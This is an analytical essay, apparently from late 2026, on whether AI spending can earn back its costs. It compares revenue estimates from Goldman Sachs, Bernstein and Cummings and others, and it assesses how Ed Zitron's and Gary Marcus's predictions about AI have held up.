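Customers' bills can rise even as prices fall, because people give better models harder work, which takes more tokens. If the price falls 13-fold and use per task rises 20-fold, the task costs 20 ÷ 13, or about 1.5 times as much. Epoch AI's figure already counts the tokens needed to reach a fixed score, so the extra use has to come from harder tasks. Microsoft has met this problem with its Copilot Cowork agent and is moving to charging by use. Its executive Charles Lamanna said some users do hundreds of tasks a week and "the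 costs can go very high" (Ma, 2026, *Hyperscalers could end up resembling airlines*). People also have to check the work, and the cost of their time is not falling 13-fold a year.

Sellers benefit from bigger bills as long as customers pay them. The risk for sellers is that prices fall faster than use grows, and Marcus takes the price cuts as evidence of a price war. In an op-ed that Ma summarises, Marcus compares the labs to airlines, which are useful and busy but earn thin margins.

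Ramp's data from businesses that track their token use give his view some support. Between the week ending September 25 and the week ending October 23, 2026, total token volume rose 37.1 percent and spending rose 8.9 percent. OpenAI's average price fell 42.4 percent. Its shares of volume and spending imply that these customers used about 27 percent more OpenAI tokens but paid the company about 14 percent less, so the extra use did not make up for the lower price. Anthropic's price fell only 15.7 percent, and by the same calculation its sales to these customers rose about 28 percent. The data are limited evidence because they cover only four weeks and a sample of firms.

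The economist Alex Tabarrok is more hopeful about competition. In *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (2026), he argues that free, openly published models are less of a threat than they seem, because the leading labs' models are also rapidly becoming cheaper to run at any given level of performance. Ramp's figures also indicate that the threat is small so far, since only 6.4 percent of the businesses that spend on AI use open models. But Kharazian has heard from companies that set a cheaper model as the default for all staff, often one from the same lab, so the labs are partly competing with their own older and smaller products, as Furman warned.

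### Does the cash-flow defence survive 2026?

In October 2025, defenders of the boom had a good answer to the dot-com comparison, and *AI isn't in a bubble* (Edwards, 2025) collected their arguments. Goldman Sachs had just published a note titled "Why we are not in a bubble … yet". Analysts at the bank ING found that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had paid for their investments from operating cash flow, the money their existing businesses bring in. Jeff Buchbinder of LPL Financial contrasted this with the dot-com years, when equipment makers lent customers the money to buy their equipment. He added that share prices were below their dot-com extremes relative to expected earnings.

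This fits Cowen's view that many so-called bubbles pay off in the long run. A company that spends its own profits can wait for that payoff, while one that has borrowed has to make payments in the meantime.

ING expected those five companies to invest a little over $400 billion in 2026. By June the expected total for the large cloud companies was above $700 billion, and cash flow no longer covered all of it. In *The AI Industry Is Losing*, Zitron quotes a finding by the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, that the companies' commitments were outpacing their earnings and free cash flow, so some had begun to borrow. In November, Reuters reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026. That is about two-fifths of the $765 billion in AI spending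 that Goldman's model estimates for the year, though some of the borrowing may pay for other things. Hatzius thinks AI-linked borrowing has helped push up long-term interest rates, which rose by about one percentage point across developed countries in 2026.

Supplier financing has also returned. Bernstein and Cummings point out that the labs have raised large sums from Nvidia and the hyperscalers, which then sell them chips and computing power. Fortune (2026) quoted Slok in August as saying that investors, rather than customers, were currently funding the boom's profits.

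So the defence of October 2025 no longer holds as stated. The large technology companies could still lose heavily on AI and survive, because advertising and ordinary cloud services earn so much. That should reassure their lenders more than their shareholders, and it offers little reassurance to the smaller firms in the supply chain that have borrowed on the assumption that the spending will continue.

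### How much revenue would be enough?

*AI Companies Are In a Race Against Time* (Bernstein and Cummings, 2026) estimates that Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX have together spent about $1.2 trillion on AI since 2024 and taken in $277 billion from it. To cover that spending and the spending forecast to 2030, the six companies would need an estimated $13.1 trillion to $18.7 trillion in revenue over ten years. This estimate assumes that chips earn money for five or six years, and it discounts future income for the cost of capital.

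A follow-up, *A Budding Consensus on AI Revenues* (Bernstein and Cummings, 2026), compares this with several independent estimates. They converge on $2.4 trillion to $3.0 trillion of additional AI revenue a year by 2030, which Bernstein and Cummings describe as five to six times the present level. That means growth of 50 to 57 percent a year over the four years from 2026, and both leading labs have recently grown much faster than that.

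But the "five to six times" figure implies that AI brings in around $500 billion a year today, which doesn't match their own model. In the earlier article they say the six companies need $520 billion to $850 billion next year, or three to four and a half times this year's revenue, so this year's must be roughly $175 billion to $190 billion. Azhar's publication Exponential View, which tried to avoid double counting, also estimated an annual rate of $175 billion, according to The AI Daily Brief. From that base, revenue has to grow 13 to 17 times by 2030, which means roughly doubling every year for four years. The "five to six times" figure presumably uses a broader definition of AI revenue, which makes the required growth look much smaller than it does in their own estimates.

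OpenAI and Anthropic have more than doubled their revenue run-rates within a year, but from a smaller base. *How quickly are Anthropic and OpenAI growing their revenue?*, by You and Bye, reports that OpenAI's run-rate tripled in a year from $13 billion, and that Anthropic's rose about sevenfold in seven months from $9 billion. It also notes that technology companies with more than $1 billion of revenue very rarely grow by over 100 percent a year. The last doubling needed to reach $2.4 trillion would have to add $1.2 trillion in a single year.

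Goldman Sachs's estimate is far smaller. Its analysts calculate that the same six companies need $1.42 trillion from 2028 to 2030, or about $470 billion a year, to earn a 15 percent return. 赵's Chinese report on the research, *高盛测算：“AI第二阶段”的“资本缺口”要怎么补？*, explains the calculation. The companies will spend $1.73 trillion on AI in 2026 and 2027, about 70 percent of it on computing equipment that lasts five years and the rest on land and buildings, which Goldman depreciates over fifteen. Depreciation therefore comes to $276 billion a year. Pre-tax profit of $164 billion and some $34 billion for power and staff bring the annual total to about $474 billion.

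Two of Goldman's choices keep its estimate of the revenue needed low. It applies the 15 percent profit to average annual spending of $863 billion, although the companies will have spent twice that. This is defensible as a rough average because the equipment loses value every year, but a 15 percent profit on the full amount would add about $164 billion a year to the revenue needed. Goldman also assumes that chips last five years. If they lasted only three, as some sceptics expect, depreciation would rise by about $160 billion a year. According to 张 in *AI资本开支冲向1.7万亿美元，回报要达到什么水平才算合理？*, Amazon has told investors that its servers break even after about three years and last five or six. Most of its expected profit therefore depends on the servers lasting well beyond the third year.

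The biggest difference from Bernstein and Cummings is that Goldman counts only two years of spending. It leaves out the $4.14 trillion it expects the companies to spend from 2028 to 2030. At the same ratio of revenue to spending, that would require about $1.1 trillion more revenue a year, for a total of about $1.6 trillion, which puts the optimistic and pessimistic estimates much closer together than their headline figures.

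Other estimates cover even more construction. Open Magazine's *AI Needs $6 Trillion in Annual Revenue by 2031* reports an estimate by the consultancy Bain, and EconoTimes' *Model Puts Mature Revenue Need at $3.55 Trillion for U.S. AI Capacity* reports one from Columbia Business School.

| Estimate | What it covers | Revenue needed per year |
|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | Six companies' spending in 2026–27 | about $0.47 trillion |
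| Bernstein and Cummings | AI spending to 2030 | $2.4–3.0 trillion |
| Columbia Business School | US capacity built by 2032 | $3.55 trillion |
| Bain | AI computing demand in 2031 | about $6 trillion |

Bain thinks existing uses of AI could bring in $1.2 trillion to $1.8 trillion a year. That would comfortably pay for the data centres of 2026 and 2027, but later ones would also need revenue from new products, such as robots and other autonomous systems.

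Goldman's best evidence that there will be enough demand is the backlog of signed cloud contracts at Amazon, Microsoft and Google. By mid-2026 the three companies had $1.69 trillion of unfulfilled contracts, 152 percent more than a year earlier. The revenue they need over 2028 to 2030 is only 59 percent of that. But the total includes contracts unrelated to AI, and a good part of it comes from a few AI labs that rely on investors to pay their bills. An order from Anthropic shows that Anthropic expects customers, but it isn't demand in addition to theirs.

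The hyperscalers can also build less if revenue disappoints, and then the largest estimates will never apply. This would limit future losses but not recover what they have already spent. A running tally by the investor dcahn (2026), in *AI's $1.5T Question*, suggests they have not been cautious so far. It compares data-centre spending with the whole industry's revenue, and its estimate of the shortfall rose from $200 billion in September 2023 to $600 billion in June 2024 and $1.5 trillion in July 2026. Cummings himself expects trillions of dollars of AI profits eventually, but he told Peck (2026), in *The AI buildout enters the show-me-the-money phase*, that he doubts they will come on the "super-accelerated timeline" that the investments require.

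### What share prices can't settle

Share prices swung sharply in the autumn of 2026. AI-related shares were already falling in late October, and in late November the Bank of England said share prices still looked "stretched" on some measures despite the recent falls, according to the same Reuters report. Yet on November 19 Anthropic completed the largest share offering on record, at $83 a share. The Associated Press reported that the price rose 17 percent on the first day. Terrats wrote in Fortune that it had dropped below $83 within a week. By December 4 it was about 45 percent above the offer price.

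Recent share prices don't prove either the sceptics or the optimists right. Technology shares have fallen, but a rise in interest rates lowers today's value of profits expected far in the future, even if nobody's forecast of AI sales has changed. A dollar of profit ten years away is worth about 9 percent less at a discount rate of 9 percent than at 8 percent. A bubble would also produce high prices like those in Anthropic's recovery, and the company's long-term prospects are unlikely to have improved by almost half in under two weeks. Its shares are also an indirect guide to whether the data centres will be profitable, because Anthropic rents most of its computing from other companies. If those companies have built too much, rents will fall, and Anthropic could prosper while they lose money.

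## Have Zitron's and Marcus's predictions failed, and have they moved the goalposts?

Nobody can yet say whether AI will earn back the money invested in it. But Marcus has been making forecasts about generative AI since before ChatGPT existed, and Zitron since 2024, so enough time has passed to check many of them.

Luu has done the most detailed check of Zitron's predictions. He started from a Reddit post that listed failed ones, but the post came from a forum of AI enthusiasts, so he worried about cherry-picking and made his own list. He asked ChatGPT for Zitron's predictions, without telling it to favour right or wrong ones, and read or skimmed the posts it linked to. Sometimes he thought ChatGPT had misread a post, usually to Zitron's disadvantage, and overruled it. He also excluded predictions that were unfalsifiable or bound to come true.

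Almost everything left on the list was wrong. Heer, in *How Accurate Have Ed Zitron's Predictions Been?*, notes that the failures run up to November 2025, so Zitron can't blame them all on inexperience in 2024. Luu found that most predictions after that date were untestable or not yet due. One of the failures, which Tsai reproduces, was Zitron's answer to a question about when the bubble would pop: "No later than Q2 2026". In the last month of that quarter, SpaceX raised $75 billion in what was then the largest share offering in history, according to CBS News' *SpaceX to buy AI coding assistant Cursor for $60 billion*.

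The review is limited because ChatGPT's list was not a random sample and one person did all the scoring. Luu says his post almost certainly contains several errors, because he gets sloppy when he reads a lot of bad reasoning in a row, and he thinks a team of independent scorers would do better. He has already corrected one entry, which he thought was about GPT-5 when Zitron probably meant GPT-4.5. Throwing out the safe predictions also removes some that Zitron would have got right, so any overall success rate is fairly meaningless, and it's more useful to look at particular cases.

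Luu's other complaint is about confidence. The Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting, squares the gap between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better. A forecaster who says 99 percent and is wrong scores 0.98, while one who says 50 percent scores 0.25 whatever happens. Someone who always claims 99 percent certainty therefore has to be right about three times in four to do as well as someone who always says 50 percent. Zitron rarely gives probabilities, so Luu infers them from his language. That is a bit unfair because exaggeration is part of his style, though readers do cite him as someone who has looked at the numbers.

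### Four predictions and what happened

**AI has peaked.** In July 2024, Zitron said generative AI was "peaking". The Argument quotes him as adding that it "cannot do much more than it is currently doing" and wasn't getting much more efficient. All of this was wrong, and so were his reasons. He thought that models would keep making things up about as often as they did then, and that developers were running out of training data. Luu thinks both arguments were weak even at the time. Software can run the code a model writes, check whether it passes its tests and make the model try again if it fails. Developers can also produce new training data by setting models tasks that a computer can mark.

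Zitron's defenders have argued that this prediction was right. When simianwords collected quotations from 2024 on Hacker News, including Zitron's view that AI could only get better "in a linear fashion", another user replied that benchmark scores do rise linearly. But in the same passage Zitron saw no signs that the underlying design could do "significantly more than it currently does", and two years of steady improvement would be enough to refute that. In January 2026 he was still calling models "basically the same as they were a year ago", though Luu says he admitted limited improvement later in the year.

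In a November 2024 talk, Zitron said of Meta that "it's a dying product, and it's kind of a dying company". Meta's revenue rose from $135 billion in 2023 to $201 billion in 2025, and its operating profit from $47 billion to $83 billion. Revenue grew another 30 percent in the first half of 2026. Zitron had relied on an outside estimate that Facebook was losing monthly users. Luu considers that estimate an outlier and says Meta's own figures contradict it.

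The claim that Meta is "dying" has no deadline, so a defender could say it may still come true. In Luu's figures, Meta's profit grew only 10 percent in the first half of 2026, which means its operating margin fell from about 42 percent to 36 percent in a year. That would support a complaint about rising costs, but Zitron claimed that Meta, Google and Microsoft were forcing AI into their products because they no longer knew how to grow, and all three have grown quickly since.

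**Gemini won't reach 500 million users.** Google wanted 500 million people using its Gemini chatbot by the end of 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Google Wants 500 Million Gemini AI Users by Year's End*. Zitron called the number "so unrealistic that someone at Google should have been fired", and named the chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Willison quotes Alphabet's results for the third quarter of 2025, when the Gemini app already had more than 650 million monthly users. It had 750 million by the end of the year, according to Luu.

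The prediction failed, but that is little evidence of whether people will pay for Gemini, because Google can put its chatbot in front of billions of people who already use its other products. Dennis Snell, one of Luu's correspondents, pointed out that Zitron should have expected this, since he had accused Google of pushing AI into everything.

**Nobody will buy Cursor.** In *AI Is A Money Trap*, Zitron wrote in August 2025 that Cursor, a coding tool that relied mainly on Anthropic's models, could only "die, or get acquired". He gave reasons why OpenAI, Anthropic and Google wouldn't buy it. He also said that if Cursor did not sell for at least $10 billion in a genuine sale, that would prove that no generative AI company had been successful. He thought it wasn't worth $10 billion and expected a deal that would leave its staff with nothing.

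SpaceX, which had absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI, agreed in June 2026 to buy Cursor's maker for $60 billion in shares (Dina, 2026, *SpaceX makes its $60bn Cursor takeover official*). It completed the purchase in August (Moon, 2026, *SpaceX has officially acquired AI coding startup Cursor*). Zitron had dismissed an earlier all-share purchase by OpenAI as "Not real money". He could say the same here, but the objection would be weaker because SpaceX's shares trade on a public market and OpenAI's did not. SpaceX's shares may well be overpriced, but they would have to lose more than five-sixths of their value before the deal was worth less than $10 billion.

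Zitron was right that Cursor's business was fragile, but wrong about what someone would pay for it. He argued that Anthropic could squeeze Cursor by raising prices while selling a rival product, Claude Code. Memorandum, a newsletter, cites Ramp figures showing that Cursor's share of corporate spending on AI coding fell from 41 percent in June 2025 to about 26 percent in May 2026, while Anthropic's reached roughly half. It also cites TechCrunch's finding that Cursor reached a slightly positive gross margin only after launching its own model, and still lost money on individual developers.

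### Did Zitron predict that OpenAI would collapse?

The Reddit list that prompted Luu's review also included a prediction, attributed to Zitron, that OpenAI would collapse within 12 to 24 months. OpenAI has not collapsed, but Luu, a strict reviewer, does not count this as a failed prediction. When he read the post, he found that Zitron had said OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money, and it did raise the money.

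Zitron made a similar conditional argument in the summer of 2024. *How Does OpenAI Survive?* listed five things OpenAI would have to do to last more than two years: manage its awkward relationship with Microsoft, raise more money than any start-up in history and keep doing so, cut its costs enormously, find entirely new uses for its models, and ensure that those uses automated enough work to justify the investment. He said explicitly that he was not predicting certain collapse.

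Luu left the "collapse or raise money" prediction out of his scoring because it was nearly bound to come true. That seems slightly too dismissive of Zitron's 2024 argument. The largest funding round of the previous decade had been $14 billion, so his claim that OpenAI needed record sums was specific, and it was correct. In March 2026 the company announced that it had raised $122 billion. But the post was wrong on two points that his critics don't usually attack. Zitron presented all five conditions as necessary, and OpenAI has now outlasted his two-year timeframe without clearly meeting the last one. He also doubted that anyone could raise so much money.

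By July 2026 he had become less careful. Miami Herald (2026) quotes him as saying that "OpenAI's collapse will be a direct result of its loss-laden economics". That is an unconditional prediction of collapse, though it has no date, and critics can fairly hold him to it.

### Marcus's lists

Marcus has tended to predict what AI will fail to do. In *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*, a January 2020 essay for The Gradient, he gave OpenAI's GPT-2 the beginnings of simple sentences to complete. When he described putting two trophies on a table and then adding another, the model gave the total as five. That August, he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis tested its successor, GPT-3, the same way in *GPT-3, Bloviator*, for MIT Technology Review. One of their stories had a thirsty person pour a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice, and GPT-3 continued it with the person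 drinking the mixture and dying.

These were real failures, but when the blogger Scott Alexander retried Marcus's examples in 2022, a newer version of GPT-3 got many of them right. Today's models handle such questions easily.

In *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, published in Nautilus in March 2022, Marcus argued that making neural networks bigger would not by itself give them real comprehension or make them trustworthy. He said researchers should combine them with symbolic methods, which use explicit rules and logic as ordinary software does. The title was badly wrong if read as a forecast that progress would stall. ChatGPT appeared eight months later, and models have improved enormously since.

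Marcus's argument held up better than the title. By Luu's own account, coding models became useful because a compiler and a set of tests catch their mistakes, and a compiler is a symbolic system. Marcus can reasonably claim some credit for that, although the networks themselves also improved in the meantime.

In May 2022, Musk said he would be surprised if artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do whatever people can, had not arrived by 2029. Marcus offered to bet him $100,000 and listed five things he predicted AI would not be able to do in 2029. Musk would win if AI could do at least three of them. Musk never took the bet, but the list is still the clearest test Marcus has set.

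| What AI would not do by 2029 | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Watch a film and say accurately what is going on, including the characters' motives | Partly met; models can follow a plot but still misread what they see |
| Read a novel and reliably answer questions that go beyond the literal text | Probably met, depending on what "reliably" means |
| Work as a competent cook in any kitchen | Not met |
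| Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description or for a non-expert | Met for length, not for "bug-free" |
| Turn arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check | Largely met; "arbitrary" is the remaining difficulty |

A lenient judge might already give AI four of the five tasks, and a strict one perhaps none. On the coding task, Luu reports that he can now get a model to build a new text search engine, with its own compiler, with a few minutes of human effort. He thinks the project would once have cost at least a million dollars in programmers' time. A strict judge could object that Luu is an expert and that nobody can promise a program of that size has no bugs, though very few human programmers would pass either. With three years to go, Marcus looks more likely to lose this bet than win it, and the cooking task is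 the one AI is least likely to pass.

### Marcus's financial calls

Marcus's predictions about business have held up better than those about technology. His 2023 warnings about lost leads and price wars were borne out, since OpenAI has fallen behind Anthropic in revenue and prices have dropped steeply. His claim that profits would be hard to find needs more qualification, because Anthropic made an operating profit in the second quarter of 2026. Marcus acknowledges that profit but attributes it to a craze for using as many tokens as possible and to heavy subsidies from Musk. In the same post he admits that inflated valuations lasted "a *lot* longer than I expected".

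A simple test of an early bubble call is whether the price later falls below its level on the day of the warning. By that test, one of Marcus's calls looks good so far. In September 2025 he called the excitement over Oracle's deal with OpenAI "peak bubble", and by mid-November 2026 Oracle's shares had fallen about 61 percent, though Marcus chose this example himself, after the fact. Zitron's doubts about OpenAI look much worse. When he asked how the company could survive, investors valued it at $80 billion, and it raised more than that in March 2026 alone.

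Marcus (2026), in *Game over, man?*, went further on 16 November, writing that it "pretty much looks like game over for the current AI bubble". Technology shares were falling. Colette Kress had become Nvidia's interim chief executive, and The Wall Street Journal expected her to rein in the company's financing of its own customers. Marcus also thought Anthropic would struggle to sell its shares three days later, during what looked like a crash. Anthropic sold them, and by 4 December they were trading well above the offer price.

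That was a poor guess about one sale, but it doesn't settle whether the larger prediction was right. Less than three weeks had passed, and shares can rally during a long decline. Marcus didn't say what would prove him wrong. A reasonable test would be whether AI shares are still below their mid-November level a year later and whether the labs and data-centre companies have struggled to raise money in the meantime.

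### What counts as moving the goalposts?

Critics say that whenever AI passes a test set by Zitron or Marcus, he moves the goalposts by quietly replacing it with a harder or different one. A fair judge would ask whether he stated the original test, whether AI or its makers met it, and whether he acknowledged the change, since there is nothing wrong with openly changing one's mind.

In The Argument, Kelsey Piper compares two of Zitron's posts to argue that he has moved the goalposts. In March 2024 he quoted companies that had told investors AI had added nothing to their revenue, and over the following months he argued that the technology would have to get much better and that it couldn't. By April 2026 he had stopped citing sceptical businesses and was devoting much of his writing to accusations of fraud. He asked, for instance, how Anthropic's monthly revenue could have risen from $700 million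 to more than $2.3 billion in four months.

Piper's charge mostly holds. Zitron stated the old test, and the models and the revenue have both met it. His best defence is that he never accepted the revenue figures, so in his view the test had not been met. That position was at least coherent until the labs' accounts became public. He has made some concessions. In *The Generative AI Con*, Zitron accepted in February 2025 that language models "have use cases", though he was plainly tired of saying so. When Vanity Fair asked about his wrong predictions, he replied that he had learned a lot since 2024, according to Heer, but that reply doesn't specify which claims he has dropped. In the same interview he guessed that without the financial excess, language models would be a $30 billion-a-year industry. OpenAI and Anthropic together took in about $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

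Piper also points out that he counts opposite outcomes as evidence for the same conclusion. He argues that companies are building too many data centres and that many of them aren't getting built. Both can be true, but if many aren't getting built, overbuilding should be less of a problem.

Lovely accuses readers who wanted to count training costs in OpenAI's gross margin of moving the goalposts. They did move them if they were trying to defend Zitron's claim about inference. But one of the sceptics' oldest arguments is that training makes the business as a whole unprofitable, and OpenAI does still lose money overall. Zitron's 2024 post on OpenAI's survival already listed up to $3 billion for training, separately from nearly $4 billion for running the models.

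Marcus offered the GPT-2 and GPT-3 examples as illustrations, and he never said he would give up his position if a model could count trophies. When Alexander pointed out that newer models passed them, Marcus answered openly that fresh examples still produced the same kinds of error. That reply is legitimate because a famous question can end up in a model's training data, so a correct answer to it may be weak evidence of the underlying ability.

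But this reply makes it impossible to disprove Marcus's claim that the weakness remains if every new failure counts as evidence and earlier successes are ignored. He would need to say how rare the errors must become before he would drop the claim. If critics have to look harder to find failures, that is some evidence that the weakness is shrinking.

Marcus's later lists mostly avoid this problem because they have dates. At the end of 2024 he made a bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, on which of ten tasks AI could do by the end of 2027. The list kept four of the five items from the Musk challenge, dropped the one about the cook and added much harder ones, such as writing Pulitzer-calibre books and making Nobel-calibre discoveries. This didn't move the goalposts, because the new list didn't replace the old one and Marcus still has to answer for the original five in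 2029.

### Do AI's promoters do the same?

A reader of Piper's article accused AI optimists of moving the goalposts. Piper had written that she pays $100 a month for Claude and gets more than that in value. The reader replied that AI was supposed to cure cancer and raise economic growth to 20 percent a year, and asked what had happened to those predictions. A Hacker News user similarly joked about having spent two or three years "6 months away" from AI taking every office job.

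This doesn't answer Piper, because she hadn't made those promises. It doesn't help Zitron either. Luu's earlier review of futurists was just as harsh. Ray Kurzweil's followers credit him with 86 percent accuracy, while Luu counted 7 percent for the same predictions. But Luu says Zitron would be exactly as wrong if those futurists had never existed.

The reader does have a point about the investment. Investors paid for forecasts, not for a useful $100 subscription, and some of those forecasts are specific enough to check. In *Reality Check*, Zitron attacked a report that OpenAI expected more than $125 billion of revenue in 2029. According to the Miami Herald, the company also expects its advertising revenue to rise from $2.4 billion in 2026 to $102 billion by 2030, which would be more than half of what Meta earned from advertising in 2025. If OpenAI misses those figures and switches to another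 measure of success, the sceptics can fairly accuse it of moving the goalposts too.
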